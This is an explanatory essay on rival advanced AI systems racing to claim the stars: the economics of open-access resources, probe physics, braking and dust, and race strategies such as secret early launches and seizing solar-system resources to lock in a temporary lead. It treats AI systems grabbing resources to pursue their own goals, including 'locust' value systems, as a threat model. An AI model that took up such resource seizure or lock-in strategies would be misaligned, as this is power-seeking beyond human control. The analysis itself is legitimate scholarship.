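# Space colonization races between rival AI systems and the burning of the cosmic commons

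## The resources at stake and why rivals would race for them

Suppose that several advanced AI systems with different goals exist at the same time, and that none can destroy or disarm the others. Whatever arrangement they reach on Earth, nearly all the matter and energy they could ever use lies around other stars and in other galaxies. If the first to arrive at a star keeps it, each system has a reason to hurry, and hurrying uses up resources that it could have put to other purposes. *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, a 1998 paper by the economist Robin Hanson, gave this outcome its name.

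Nobody owns those stars. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 rules out national appropriation of celestial bodies. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, calls the treaty's language on this unambiguous, but governments still disagree about what follows from it. Signatories of the Artemis Accords, a later set of principles that the United States sponsors, maintain that extracting resources is not inherently appropriation. China and Russia have declined to join the accords. A ban on claims also doesn't settle who may use which resources. Hanson adds that the limit on travel speed makes it hard to see how anyone could enforce a title to a star that no one has yet reached.

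### Which goals give a reason to expand

Physicist S. Jay Olson's *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) argues that more resources would help with practically any final goal. With more resources, a system built to prove theorems could power more computers, one that aims at a large, happy population could house more people, and one that aims to make as many copies as possible of some useless object could make more of them. Although their goals differ, all three systems would value another star, and they would be rivals for it because the same star cannot fully serve all three.

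An AI system gains nothing directly from a distant galaxy if its goal is only to keep one planet as it is, to finish a fixed task and stop, or to leave other places alone. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, allows for descendants who seek minimal disturbance alongside others who grab what they can as fast as they can. An impatient system also has little reason to seek distant galaxies. If it discounts the future by one part in a million per year, it values a galaxy that it will reach in a billion years at about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of its undiscounted worth, which is effectively zero. A system with modest goals might still settle some nearby stars for protection if it feared what its neighbours would do with them.

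Several astronomers once hoped that restraint would prevail on its own. Hanson quotes Michael Papagiannis, who thought that only civilizations that gave up material growth would survive, and Carl Sagan and William Newman, who thought that aggressive ones would destroy themselves before they could spread. Hanson regards these views as intuitions about society without a worked-out theory behind them. Olson objects more specifically that restraint requires every participant to agree, since any one of them could start expanding by launching a single fast craft that can copy itself. This argument is strong for a civilization with billions of independent actors but weaker for three or four AI systems, which might watch each other closely and come to terms. It does establish that a single system that abstains doesn't prevent the race and leaves more for the others.

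### The reachable universe

The accelerating expansion of space limits what anyone can claim, because a signal sent today at the speed of light will never arrive at galaxies beyond a certain distance. The reachable universe is everything that a probe launched now could still reach. (Forum writers often call it "the lightcone".) In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calls it the affectable universe and gives it a radius of 16.5 billion light-years. It holds about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 per cent of those that astronomers can in principle observe today. *Space races*, Anders Sandberg's 2018 report on very fast settlement, uses a radius of about 4.7 billion parsecs, or 15.4 billion light-years. The two figures differ by about 7 per cent, too little to affect any of the arguments. Both rest on the standard cosmological model, and Ord warns that the limits would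 need recalculating if the expansion turned out not to accelerate.

Both limits assume travel at the speed of light. A probe that maintained half that speed would get half as far, so its possible destinations would lie within one eighth of the volume.

Sandberg gives rough counts of the stars that could be targets, with 10¹⁰ in the galaxy, 10¹⁵ in a supercluster (a very large grouping of galaxies) and 10²² in the reachable universe. An earlier paper, *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), puts the Milky Way at 2.5 × 10¹¹ stars, 25 times the round figure, and the visible universe at 5 × 10²². If less than 5 per cent of the stars in the visible universe are in reach, the total comes to no more than about 2.5 × 10²¹. The ratios matter more than the exact values. On Sandberg's numbers, a system that secured only the Milky Way would hold one part in a trillion of what is available.

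Most of the resources are also far away, because most of a sphere's volume lies near its surface. About half of the reachable universe is in the outermost fifth of its radius, so rivals competing for most of it would have to make journeys that take billions of years.

A civilization without rivals has little reason to hurry. Ord calculates that each year of delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach, or one part in 5 billion of those now within reach. A delay of a million years would lose about 0.02 per cent, and it would take 50 million years to lose 1 per cent. He concludes that waiting a year is worthwhile if it makes spacecraft faster by even one part in 5 billion, or improves the chance of success by as much.

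A rival changes this calculation.

The pressure to launch early comes almost entirely from competitors, because waiting loses very little of the reachable universe. Suppose two AI systems aim at the same galaxy 100 million light-years away, and one plans to spend a thousand years on research before launching. Without a rival, it would lose about one part in 5 million of the reachable universe by waiting, and would probably gain far more from better probes. But if the other system launches at once, the first will find the galaxy occupied unless it can make up the thousand years in flight. The same is true of every other galaxy that both systems aim at.

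### Probes

In this literature, a probe is a small craft carrying an AI that can build industry and more probes from local material at its destination. The sender only has to land one working probe on an asteroid or planet, rather than ship a colony. This is why Olson describes the cost of intergalactic expansion as nearly zero.

Armstrong and Sandberg distinguish the replicator, which does the copying, from the complete vehicle, which also needs the means to slow down. They assume the replicator weighs 30 grams, including the AI and its manipulator arms. They base this figure on examples from nature, such as an acorn, which can weigh a gram and contains what it needs to build an oak from soil, air and sunlight. Data storage adds little mass, since DNA holds around 10²¹ bits per gram, and they expect the AI and its blueprints to take up no more than a few grams. Their upper bound is 500 tons,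 from a 1980 design that relied on very conservative engineering and needed 500 years to copy itself.

No one has built anything like the lighter version, and the estimate assumes that technology will eventually match whatever living things already do. *Self replicating probes in SETI* (2022) describes self-replication technology as imminent, while Olson considers it a greater challenge than fast spacecraft. The date makes little difference to a race between very advanced systems, as long as the technology is possible.

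Most of the differences between AI and human settlers would make a race easier for AIs to enter. Armstrong and Sandberg note that a ship with human couples, life support and a factory would also count as a self-copying probe, but it would weigh thousands of tons and could accelerate only gently, and its crew would have to remain a functioning society for the whole trip. Ord adds that a craft travelling between groups of galaxies must last for millions of years and still be able to brake and build at the end, which he thinks would be particularly difficult for flesh-and-blood humans. An AI can stay switched off in flight, and the long wait is no disadvantage to it if its goals place no weight on when a result arrives.

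If computers can run human minds, a spacecraft could populate a settlement by carrying minds as data instead of living passengers. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a gram of diamond, with two carbon isotopes as ones and zeros, could store the minds of roughly the population of Britain.

Copying matters most for rivalry. A system that sends out a copy of itself has much better grounds for expecting its own goals to govern the new settlement than a government that sends out human colonists, since the government cannot know what the colonists' grandchildren will want. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (Forethought, 2026) suggests that backups, error-correction and formally verified software may one day make AI systems perfectly reliable, though it concedes that nobody can achieve this today. To the extent that copying works, a distant star is worth almost as much to the sender as a near one,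 and so is worth racing for.

### Open access

Economists call a resource open access when nobody owns it until someone takes it. The sole owner of a fishery would keep the fleet small, because beyond a certain number, an extra boat mostly catches fish that the other boats would have caught anyway. If nobody owns the fishery, a person deciding whether to launch that extra boat ignores this loss, since it falls on others, and launches if his own catch is worth more than his costs. Boats keep arriving until the average one barely covers its costs. The fleet may still land plenty of fish, but the profit a sole owner would have made has been spent on hulls, fuel and wages, and no single captain could restore it by staying in port.

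Unclaimed stars are like fish in an open fishery, where whoever gets to them first can take them. A system that launches faster probes than it otherwise would, or sends three where one would do, brings very few additional stars within reach. It mostly claims stars that its rival would have reached. The rival can respond in kind, and both may end up with about the share they would have had if neither had made the extra effort. Burning the cosmic commons means using up the resources of space in order to claim more of them before a rival does. Hanson's model of an expanding frontier assumes that a star belongs to whoever lands there first, and sets aside differences in how hard stars are to defend.

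The comparison with fishing has limits. A boat's fuel comes from outside the fishery, but a probe's energy comes from the same kind of resource the AI systems are racing to claim, so no system can use more than it already holds or use it faster than it can extract it. Fishing profits vanish because newcomers can always join, whereas a handful of AI systems is a closed group. Each system would also bear a good part of the waste itself, which gives it some reason to hold back.

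### Three different losses

The word "waste" covers at least three things in this debate, and an argument about one of them often says little about the others.

Rivals in a race use extra matter and energy to arrive first. They send faster probes, more of them, and some that will probably fail. In *The Great Filter*, an essay on the absence of visible aliens, Hanson expects increasingly fast and risky craft to make ever longer journeys for a chance of being first. Forethought calls the size of this waste "pretty unclear" and says it depends partly on whether anyone could quickly harvest most of a star's energy to launch probes. Sandberg adds that resources may be worth far more if their owners save them for the distant future, and cites a factor of 10³⁰. That figure depends on a separate, speculative argument about late use, and it applies only to the resources a race consumes.

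Colonizers begin using resources for guarding and fighting after they arrive. Racing stops when there is nothing left to claim, but neighbours who distrust each other may maintain defences for as long as an attack could reach them. Ord estimates that the expansion of the universe will end this threat between groups of galaxies after roughly 150 billion years, by cutting them off from each other. Within a group, the threat could last longer. Sandberg assumes that attacks will not happen, because an owner can threaten to destroy its resources before an invader gets them. If an owner carried out that threat, the destroyed resources would also count as losses from guarding and fighting.

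Resources can also go to goals that nobody else values, perhaps without any physical waste. A system that turns a million galaxies into copies of a useless object has used them efficiently by its own standard, but everyone else has lost them. Racing could make this outcome more likely. Forethought worries that a free-for-all would favour "locust" value systems, whose only aim is to acquire and consume. But it could also happen without a race, if one system with goals nobody else values started with more resources than the others.

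A race could therefore use little energy and still end badly if a locust took most of the stars, or use a lot of energy and leave the remaining resources to owners most parties would accept. A speed limit on probes would reduce the energy used in racing, but it wouldn't affect what the winners do with the resources they claim.

The main disagreement is over how much of the resources racing would use up. Hanson compares the frontier to a wildfire that burns up most of the easy kindling, while Sandberg calculates that the resources spent on speed would be very small compared with the space they open up.

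## What it costs to send a probe faster

Sandberg bases his claim that racing wastes little on how a civilization would divide a given mass of material between building probes and powering their launch. He assumes that a technologically mature civilization can convert matter completely into energy, so he can measure both uses in kilograms.

### The energy budget

Near the speed of light, large amounts of extra energy add very little speed. Physicists therefore describe fast objects by the Lorentz factor, γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²), where v is the object's speed and c is the speed of light. The factor equals 1 at rest, 2 at 87 per cent of light speed and 10 at 99.5 per cent, and it has no upper limit. A probe of mass m has kinetic energy (γ − 1)mc².

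Suppose a civilization has a mass R, makes a fraction f of it into probes and converts the rest into energy. The conversion yields (1 − f)Rc². The probes have a total mass of fR, so launching all of them at the same speed takes (γ − 1)fRc². Setting the two amounts equal gives

γ = 1/f and v = c√(1 − f²).

A civilization that makes half its mass into probes can launch them at a Lorentz factor (γ) of 2. To reach γ = 10, it can make only a tenth of its mass into probes, and to reach γ = 100, only a hundredth. For probes of a given mass, the number it can launch is inversely proportional to γ.

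If a civilization wants its last probe to arrive as early as possible, the best plan is for all its probes to arrive at the same time, because any energy that gets a probe to a near target ahead of the others would do more good on a distant one. Sandberg works this out for a universe that isn't expanding, where each probe's speed is proportional to the distance of its target and only those bound for the outer edge approach the speed of light. He finds that the civilization can turn about 27 per cent of its mass into probes, with an average γ of 3.7. But his own energy formula gives 42 per cent (4/(3π)) and an average γ of about 2.4, so the printed figures seem to omit a factor of 2. With the corrected figures, expansion takes less energy, which supports his argument.

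Complete conversion of matter into energy is a much bigger assumption. Fusing deuterium with tritium releases only about 0.375 per cent of the fuel's mass as energy. Even if it wasted nothing, a fusion-powered launcher would need about 270 kilograms of fuel per kilogram of probe to reach γ = 2, and 2,400 kilograms to reach γ = 10.

Slow probes take little energy to send under any of these assumptions. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) estimates that sending a probe at a tenth of light speed takes about 10¹⁵ joules. A civilization that controlled the energy of a whole planet, which the paper puts at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ watts, would produce that much in a tenth of a second or less.

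A sender might also use a pulsar to supply the energy for the launch. *Pulsars as natural launchers of interstellar probes* (Osmanov, 2026) proposes using these rapidly spinning neutron stars because of their very strong magnetic fields. An electrically charged probe would follow a field line as the star swung it around, and would accelerate outward like a bead on a spinning rod until the field could no longer hold it. Osmanov calculates that the fastest-spinning pulsars could bring probes to a γ of about 25, and that ordinary ones could bring them to at least 4 per cent of light speed.

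The probes in this calculation have radii of only 10 to 1,000 nanometres. The smallest reach the highest speeds, but Osmanov expects they could do only simple tasks. Even the largest, if solid, would weigh about 10⁻¹¹ grams, far less than Armstrong and Sandberg's 30-gram replicator. Armstrong and Sandberg cite a design for a self-copying molecular machine that would fit this size range, at about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ grams, but they know of no way to engineer it. Osmanov's calculation is theoretical and covers only the launch, so his probes would still need some way to stop.

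### Fuel for braking

A launcher can stay at home, but a probe usually has to carry its own means of slowing down. If it brakes with a rocket whose exhaust leaves at speed u, the ratio of its launch mass to its payload is

[γ(1 + v/c)]^(c/u).

The best possible rocket would turn all its fuel into a beam of light, so that u = c. Sandberg calculates that a probe with such a rocket must weigh 3.7 times its payload at γ = 2, 5.8 times at γ = 3 and 19.9 times at γ = 10. At high speeds the ratio is close to 2γ. The launcher has to accelerate the braking fuel along with the payload, so each kilogram of payload needs about 2γ² kilograms of mass-energy in total, or 200 kilograms at γ = 10 and 20,000 at γ = 100.

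Less efficient rockets quickly become impractical because exhaust speed appears in the exponent of the rocket equation. For a 30-gram replicator launched at 99 per cent of light speed, Armstrong and Sandberg calculate a launch mass of 3.2 kilograms with an antimatter rocket and about 1.3 billion tonnes with a fusion rocket. A fission rocket would have to be more massive than Jupiter. At 80 per cent of light speed, the fusion rocket needs only 13.6 tonnes, and at 50 per cent, the fission rocket needs 31 tonnes. The speed of a race therefore depends heavily on which rockets the rivals can build.

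Even the launch mass of 13.6 tonnes may be too low, because it assumes an exhaust speed of 8.4 per cent of light speed. *The Physics of Interstellar Travel* (Bailer-Jones, 2026) gives 3.3 per cent for the best-known fusion rocket design, the Daedalus study of the 1970s, and 5 per cent for a more recent concept. At 5 per cent, the same 30-gram replicator would need a launch mass of about 100,000 tonnes to stop from 80 per cent of light speed.

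Probes might save fuel by braking against their surroundings. A magnetic sail, a large superconducting loop that pushes against charged particles in space, could slow a craft without exhaust. Bailer-Jones notes that such sails would be tens or hundreds of kilometres across and weigh tonnes even with materials that don't yet exist, so they suit only craft that are already heavy. For a probe bound for a very distant galaxy, the expansion of the universe could do the braking instead. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine one-kilogram probes of this kind, with just enough fuel for steering. But a probe that coasts almost to a halt takes far longer to arrive, a serious drawback in a race.

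### Dust, gas and spare probes

Fast probes also have to survive collisions with dust. Sandberg sets the limit at the impact energy that would break every chemical bond in the probe, about 66 megajoules per kilogram for diamond. A heavier probe can absorb more energy, so it can travel faster through the same dust.

Typical interstellar grains weigh around 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms and, by this test, would not stop even a 30-gram probe. Rare large grains matter much more. A 30-gram probe that must survive a grain of 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ kilograms, which Sandberg considers a plausible hazard, can travel at only 13 per cent of light speed. A 5-kilogram probe could survive the same grain at 91 per cent. The test may allow speeds that are too high, because a real impact would concentrate its energy in a narrow cone, although shielding could help. Astronomers are also unsure how many large grains there are.

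Dust damage looks manageable on journeys to the nearest stars. Bailer-Jones cites simulations in which about a centimetre of graphite or quartz protects a craft at 5 to 10 per cent of light speed from all but the largest grains. *Science from the In Situ Exploration of the Proxima Centauri System* (2026) estimates that dust would wear away about half a millimetre on the way to Proxima Centauri. At the same rate, a trip of a thousand light-years through the galaxy would remove about 12 centimetres. Space between galaxies is much emptier, and Armstrong and Sandberg suggest setting up launch sites a few thousand parsecs outside the Milky Way if the dust inside it proves too dangerous.

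The thin hydrogen between the stars hits a fast probe as a beam of high-energy protons, which does damage mainly through heat and radiation. Sandberg calculates that this beam delivers 46 kilowatts per square metre at γ = 2 and 150 kilowatts at γ = 3, and his formula gives about 2.4 megawatts at γ = 10. A cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at γ = 12.2. A cylinder one metre long with a front face of one square centimetre could go up to γ = 96, because it meets less gas and has more surface to radiate heat relative to its front face. Gangwar (2026), in *Analytical Scaling of Relativistic Drag in the Interstellar Medium*, also finds that the gas heats a fast probe severely while barely slowing it, and favours needle-like shapes.

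Besides producing heat, the protons can create new particles. Yurtsever and Wilkinson (2015), in *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight*, calculate that collisions between protons begin to create pions at γ = 1.3 and antiprotons at γ = 9.1. Thick shielding or magnetic deflection might protect the probe from the radiation at modest speeds. Drag from the microwave radiation that fills the universe becomes significant only at a γ of about 10⁸, and other limits would almost certainly keep a probe made of ordinary matter well below that speed.

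A sender can accept some losses and launch spares. A probe with front area A that travels a distance d through space with n dangerous grains per unit volume has a probability e^(−Adn) of avoiding them all, so the sender must launch about e^(Adn) probes for each one that arrives. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that the sender needs 31 probes, which they round up to 40, if each has a front area of one square centimetre and travels at 99 per cent of light speed to the edge of its range. For slower probes, two are enough.

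The number of probes needed grows exponentially with the number of dangerous grains, so these figures are very sensitive to errors in the dust estimate. With ten times as many dangerous grains, the sender would need 31¹⁰ probes for each target, or nearly 10¹⁵. Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge that an error of this size would make it problematic to reach anything outside the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. They name dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest parts of their design.

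### How stops extend a probe's reach

As space expands, a coasting probe loses speed relative to the galaxies around it. A probe launched at half the speed of light can reach about 4 billion light-years, measured in today's distances, and the expansion keeps everything beyond that out of its reach. Sandberg reports that a chain of probes gets 86 per cent further if the probe stops every billion years, builds a successor from local material and launches it at the original speed. That multiplies the accessible volume by more than six. At 80 per cent of light speed, stops add 60 per cent to the distance.

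At each such stop, the probe has to launch only one successor, plus any spares, and a few decades of construction hardly matter on a journey of a billion years. But the probe needs somewhere to stop, and Sandberg thinks convenient sources of matter may be around 100 million parsecs apart. Stopping more than once every billion years would add almost no distance, because at that rate a probe travelling at half the speed of light already gets nearly as far as it would by re-accelerating continuously.

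These calculations assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, has a constant density. *Beyond j=1* (2026) discusses results from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a large galaxy survey, that disfavour this assumption at roughly 3 to 4 standard deviations when combined with other data. Turyshev (2026), in *Dark Energy After DESI DR2*, calls the mismatch with constant dark energy mild and shows how errors in measuring supernovae could affect the result.

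*DESI Dark Secrets* (2025) examines a simple model of changing dark energy that fits the data. In this model, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its density rises to large positive values in the future. Dark energy would then thin out, the expansion would stop accelerating, and there would be no fixed limit on what a slow probe could eventually reach. A civilization would therefore have even less reason to send fast probes unless it had rivals. The paper treats this distant future as an odd feature of the model, not a forecast, and looks for alternatives without it.

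### The lag behind light

A probe travelling a distance L at a constant speed v arrives L/v − L/c later than a light signal. When v is close to c, this lag is about L/(2γ²) years, with L in light-years. The table below applies the formulas above to a journey of a billion light-years, using the exact expression for the lag and assuming an ideal photon rocket for braking.

| γ | Speed | Lag behind light | Kinetic energy per kg of probe, in units of c² | Total mass-energy per kg of payload |
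|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.866c | 155 million years | 1 kg | 7.5 kg |
| 3 | 0.943c | 61 million years | 2 kg | 17.5 kg |
| 10 | 0.995c | 5 million years | 9 kg | 200 kg |
| 100 | 0.99995c | 50,000 years | 99 kg | 20,000 kg |

Raising a probe's γ from 10 to 100 takes 11 times the kinetic energy for the same mass. If the probe has to carry braking fuel, it also becomes ten times heavier, so the total energy per kilogram of payload rises about a hundredfold. In return, the probe's lag behind light falls to a hundredth.

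If the civilization's probes stop and re-accelerate, the extra speed adds little to what it can reach. Their range is proportional to their speed, so at γ = 10 they can reach about 98.5 per cent of the reachable universe, and a higher γ could add at most the remaining 1.5 per cent. Speed matters more if the probes never stop. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a single launch at 99 per cent of light speed reaches 13.3 billion light-years, which covers about 65 per cent of the volume within Sandberg's limit of 15.4 billion. Faster launches could therefore add up to half as much again.

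In a race, the same extra speed can decide which system takes a galaxy. If two AI systems send probes to a galaxy a billion light-years away, one at γ = 10 and the other at γ = 100, the faster probe arrives nearly 5 million years earlier, so its sender could launch 4.9 million years after the other and still get there first. More generally, Sandberg says that a system travelling a billion light-years at close to light speed should be willing to wait a year for a speed gain of one part in a billion.

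Over short distances the launch date matters far more. The lead gained by a faster probe shrinks in proportion to the distance, to about 500 years across the Milky Way and six months for a star 100 light-years away. If a rival's probe were travelling to that star at γ = 10, a system that launched a year later could not catch up at any speed. Rivals would therefore have reason to hurry their launches to nearby stars but spend longer on better probes for distant galaxies.

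### Six hours of sunlight

*Eternity in six hours* takes its title from the launch plan that needs the most energy among those for probes that brake with rockets. Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to show that a civilization confined to one solar system could send a probe to every galaxy within reach. Their civilization powers its launches with sunlight collected by a Dyson swarm, a vast number of mirrors orbiting the Sun. They don't assume that it can convert matter completely into energy.

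The material for the mirrors comes from Mercury. Machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on its surface and use the power to mine the planet and launch material into orbit, where they turn it into mirrors that supply more power for mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that processing each batch takes five years, that half of Mercury is usable and that a tenth of the collected energy goes into lifting material. Growth is exponential, so the machines take the planet apart in 31 years, removing most of the mass in the last four.

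The swarm then powers fixed launchers such as coilguns, which accelerate objects with magnetic coils, or lasers that push the probes. The calculation allows for losses, with the swarm capturing a third of the Sun's output and the launchers turning half of that into motion. The results for a 30-gram replicator depend on the rocket it uses for braking:

| Braking rocket | Launch speed | Launch mass | Galaxies in reach | Probes per galaxy | Time to collect the energy |
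|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 0.5c | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 0.8c | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 0.99c | 5 kg | 4.13 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |

The fusion plan uses 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules. The antimatter plan sends over a hundred times as many probes, faster and to more galaxies, but needs less than half as much energy because a better braking rocket makes each probe much lighter. When a probe arrives in a galaxy, it builds its own swarm and sends probes to the stars there. Two or three generations of probes would be enough to settle every reachable star.

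Such a launch would be feasible even with large errors in most of the inputs. With a fusion exhaust at 5 per cent of light speed, the rockets would be heavier, and collecting the energy to launch them would take nearly five years instead of six hours. With Armstrong and Sandberg's upper-bound replicator of 500 tonnes, collecting the energy for the fusion plan would take 11,400 years. A civilization without rivals could wait out either delay. The main threat to the plan is a much higher density of large dust grains than assumed.

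A probe launched with little energy may be too slow to beat a rival's. Even ignoring the expansion of the universe, a probe at 80 per cent of light speed would reach a galaxy a billion light-years away about 240 million years after a probe at 99 per cent. A rival with antimatter rockets could therefore claim almost every distant galaxy on the list. The six-hour figure is for the energy needed to settle an empty universe, and the paper uses it to show that this is possible, without trying to find the fastest method.

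### Sandberg's verdict on waste

Sandberg then asked how many resources the fastest method would use, and concluded that large-scale settlement need not waste a significant amount. At his average γ of 3.7, the mass of one solar system would be enough to send about 54,000 tonnes of probes to each of the 10²² stars in the reachable universe. He gives a figure ten times smaller, which doesn't match his other numbers. The 54,000 tonnes is far more than a 30-gram replicator needs, even with spares and a good braking rocket.

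He also considers how much farther out a civilization would have to harvest matter to launch at higher speeds. The energy needed is roughly proportional to γ, and the matter available grows with the cube of the radius settled, so the radius it must harvest grows only as the cube root of γ. Going from γ = 2 to γ = 10⁸ would multiply that radius by 464, but it would still be very small compared with billions of light-years.

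This calculation keeps the mass of each probe fixed. If the probes carry their own braking fuel, the mass-energy needed for launch rises with γ², and launching at γ = 100 takes about 2,700 times as much as launching at γ = 2. If launching at γ = 2 used up a whole solar system, launching at γ = 100 would use up the matter within about 55 light-years, at the density Sandberg uses for nearby space. That would be a severe loss for anyone who cared about those particular stars, but it is a negligible part of the reachable universe. His conclusion about the resources needed for speed therefore holds up, so long as the probes have very efficient brakes.

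He still thinks settlement could lead to major waste, through conflict or through using resources too early. Once settlers are too far apart to coordinate, they may have no way to correct bad ground rules.

Sending a probe faster takes few extra resources, but that doesn't limit how many probes a civilization might send. Sandberg gives two situations in which it could be rational to put almost any amount of resources into sending more. One is a journey so dangerous that only an enormous number of spares gives any hope of success. This would apply to most of the reachable universe if large dust grains were ten times as common as Armstrong and Sandberg assume.

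The other case arises when rivals have reached the highest speed their probes can survive. A system with more resources can normally beat a poorer one by sending faster probes to the same targets, but at the speed limit this advantage disappears. Each side can then improve its chances only by sending more probes, which Sandberg compares to lottery tickets. Heating alone might limit probes inside a galaxy to a γ between 12 and 96, depending on their shape, and advanced AI systems with similar technology could plausibly all reach that limit. Sandberg's reassuring conclusion is therefore weakest for closely matched rivals, although writers in 2026 still disagreed about whether using more resources would win them any territory.

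## Rivals starting from the same solar system

How closely matched two rivals are depends on what each has when the launches begin. Sandberg studies this with a simple race between two groups that start from the same place at the same moment. They have the same technology, but one has more mass to turn into probes and energy. Each tries to claim as much of the surrounding universe as it can, and whichever reaches a target first keeps it.

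### Why the richer side wins

If each group knows the other's plans, the richer one takes everything by sending probes of the same mass to the same destinations and using its extra resources to make them faster. On Sandberg's energy budget, a group with mass R that launches N probes of mass m can give each a Lorentz factor of γ = R/(Nm). If both groups launch the same number of equally heavy probes, the probes' Lorentz factors are in the same ratio as the groups' resources.

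A tiny advantage in resources is enough to win the race. Suppose one AI system holds 51 per cent of the solar system and its rival holds 49 per cent. If the rival launches its probes at γ = 10, the first system can launch at γ = 10.4, and its probes will arrive about 390,000 years earlier over a distance of a billion light-years. The rival uses up nearly half the solar system and gains nothing.

Across the Milky Way, the same advantage gives a lead of only 39 years, and over 100 light-years, two weeks. A richer system with resources in reserve could launch that much later than its rival and still arrive first. It would have plenty of time to notice and respond to a launch towards a distant galaxy, but would need to learn of a launch towards a nearby star almost at once.

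### Secrecy, speed limits and head starts

A poorer group can improve its position by aiming fewer but faster probes at the targets it wants most. Suppose one group has 60 per cent of the resources, the other has 40 per cent, and there are 1,000 equally good targets. If both spread their resources evenly, the richer group wins all 1,000. If the poorer group secretly aims at only 600 of them, it can spend 11 per cent more on each than its rival does, and it wins all 600.

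If the richer group finds out, it can outspend its rival on the same 600 targets and still have nearly a third of its resources left for the other 400. Its probes to those 400 would be slower, but no rival is heading there. Sandberg concludes that secrecy and randomly chosen targets would be important, because a rival can beat any plan it can predict.

Once both groups' probes travel at the highest speed they can survive, each launch becomes what Sandberg calls a lottery ticket. A probe wins if it happens to arrive slightly before its competitor, or if the competitor fails on the way. If every probe is equally likely to win, a group with resources R₁ facing a rival with resources R₂ has a chance of R₁/(R₁ + R₂) of winning each target. A group with 40 per cent of the resources would then win about 40 per cent of the targets, instead of none. Sandberg gives the chance as R₁/R₂, but this exceeds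 1 when the first group is richer. The richer group might do somewhat better by covering the safest targets thoroughly and leaving its rival to risk dangerous journeys or unreliable probes.

A shared speed limit also makes a head start much more valuable. If the probes are reliable, an AI that launches a day before its rival reaches every destination a day earlier, and the rival can't catch up however many resources it uses. Rivals that expect to reach the limit therefore have a strong reason to launch first.

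Sandberg adds that one group can permanently outrun another by settling regions that the expansion of space has put beyond the other's reach. If both travel close to the speed of light, a thousand-year head start would secure only about 3,000 of the 20 billion galaxies in reach, based on Ord's estimate that each year of delay loses about three. A large difference in speed matters far more. A system whose probes can never exceed half the speed of light could compete for only an eighth of the volume of the reachable universe, and a faster rival would have the rest to itself.

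### When waiting for better engines pays

The race so far assumes that both groups have the best technology they will ever have. If engines are still improving, a system may arrive sooner by launching later. A probe that leaves now at speed v₁ covers a distance L in a time L/v₁, while one that leaves after a delay d at the higher speed v₂ arrives after d + L/v₂. Waiting pays if

L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d.

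Suppose research could raise a probe's speed from 50 to 80 per cent of light speed. The faster probe would save 0.75 years for every light-year travelled, so it could leave up to 3.3 years after the slower one without arriving later at a star 4.4 light-years away. It could leave up to 75 years later for a star 100 light-years away, and up to 75,000 years later for a journey across the Milky Way.

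Sandberg argues that the richer group should launch early only if it expects further research to add less speed than its extra resources already do. Rational rivals might therefore all wait until their technology stops improving, and the richer one would then win. The poorer group can predict this, so it has a reason to launch early and in secret.

An early launch helps most in reaching nearby stars. If the poorer group launches at half the speed of light and its rival follows at almost full light speed, the early probe loses one year of its lead per light-year. A head start of 30 years would secure only the stars within 30 light-years, but those stars could supply the energy for a faster launch to more distant ones.

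### Gathering nearby resources first

Sandberg illustrates this strategy with a race to a destination 200 light-years away. One group has 80 per cent of a solar system's resources, which lets it travel at 0.83c and arrive in 240 years. The other can reach only 0.55c and would need 361 years if it set out directly. If it first expands through nearby space and gathers resources there before launching towards the destination, it arrives after 214 years.

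After expanding for t years at speed v, the second group controls a sphere of radius vt. If usable resources have a density ρ, the sphere contains

R(t) = (4π/3)ρv³t³.

The resources grow with the cube of the time spent gathering. Sandberg takes the density ρ to be 0.004 solar systems per cubic light-year and assumes the group uses all its resources for speed, so that γ = 1 + R(t)/(Nm). After about 12 years the sphere has a radius of 6.6 light-years and contains nearly five solar systems. That gives the probes a γ of about 5.9, or 98.5 per cent of light speed, and they need another 203 years to arrive. The group loses if it gathers for less than 7 years, because its probes are too slow, or for more than 40, because they leave too late.

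The example leaves out the time needed to build an industry at each new star. Sandberg notes that this could make the strategy fail, and that *Eternity in six hours* put the time at about 40 years. With that delay, the second group would arrive after about 255 years and lose. The delay matters less over longer journeys. If the destination were 2,000 light-years away, the second group would win by more than 300 years despite the delay.

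The example also assumes a very heavy fleet. Most of a solar system's resources would yield speeds as low as 0.83c only if the probes together weighed as much as all of those resources, and Sandberg doesn't count the resources needed to make them. If the fleet weighed a hundredth as much, even the poorer group could launch at a γ of about 21. On a journey of 200 light-years, it would then arrive only 11 weeks after its rival, so spending years gathering resources first would make it lose by more. But on a journey of 2 million light-years, the gap would be about 2,100 years, and a few decades of gathering could easily be worthwhile. The strategy is therefore most useful for journeys between galaxies.

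Settling nearby stars first helps the poorer group only if the richer group leaves those stars unclaimed. Sandberg calls the richer group's direct launch to distant stars a major strategic mistake, because its faster probes could have claimed the nearby stars first and then launched from there. If both groups play well, the richer one wins both the nearby and the distant stars. The outcome may then depend on which group holds more of the solar system when the first probes leave.

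### Competition for the solar system

Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so rivals that divide up the rest could end up in very different positions. *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (2019) argues that there is no good reason why an economy in space would not grow exponentially, as economies on Earth do. At the paper's example rate of 3.5 per cent a year, growing a billionfold would take about 600 years. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) estimates that the number of machines and factories could double about once a year after AI can do all human work. At that rate, a billionfold increase would take about 30 years.

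The Forethought essay argues that a country could use a temporary technological, economic or military lead to seize these unclaimed resources and so make its lead permanent. Suppose a country produces 90 per cent of the world's output because it has better technology. Eventually it runs out of technologies to discover, and the others catch up. But if it has already taken 90 per cent of the solar system's matter and sunlight, matching its technology won't give the others any more of either. The same reasoning would apply to an AI system with a temporary lead over its rivals.

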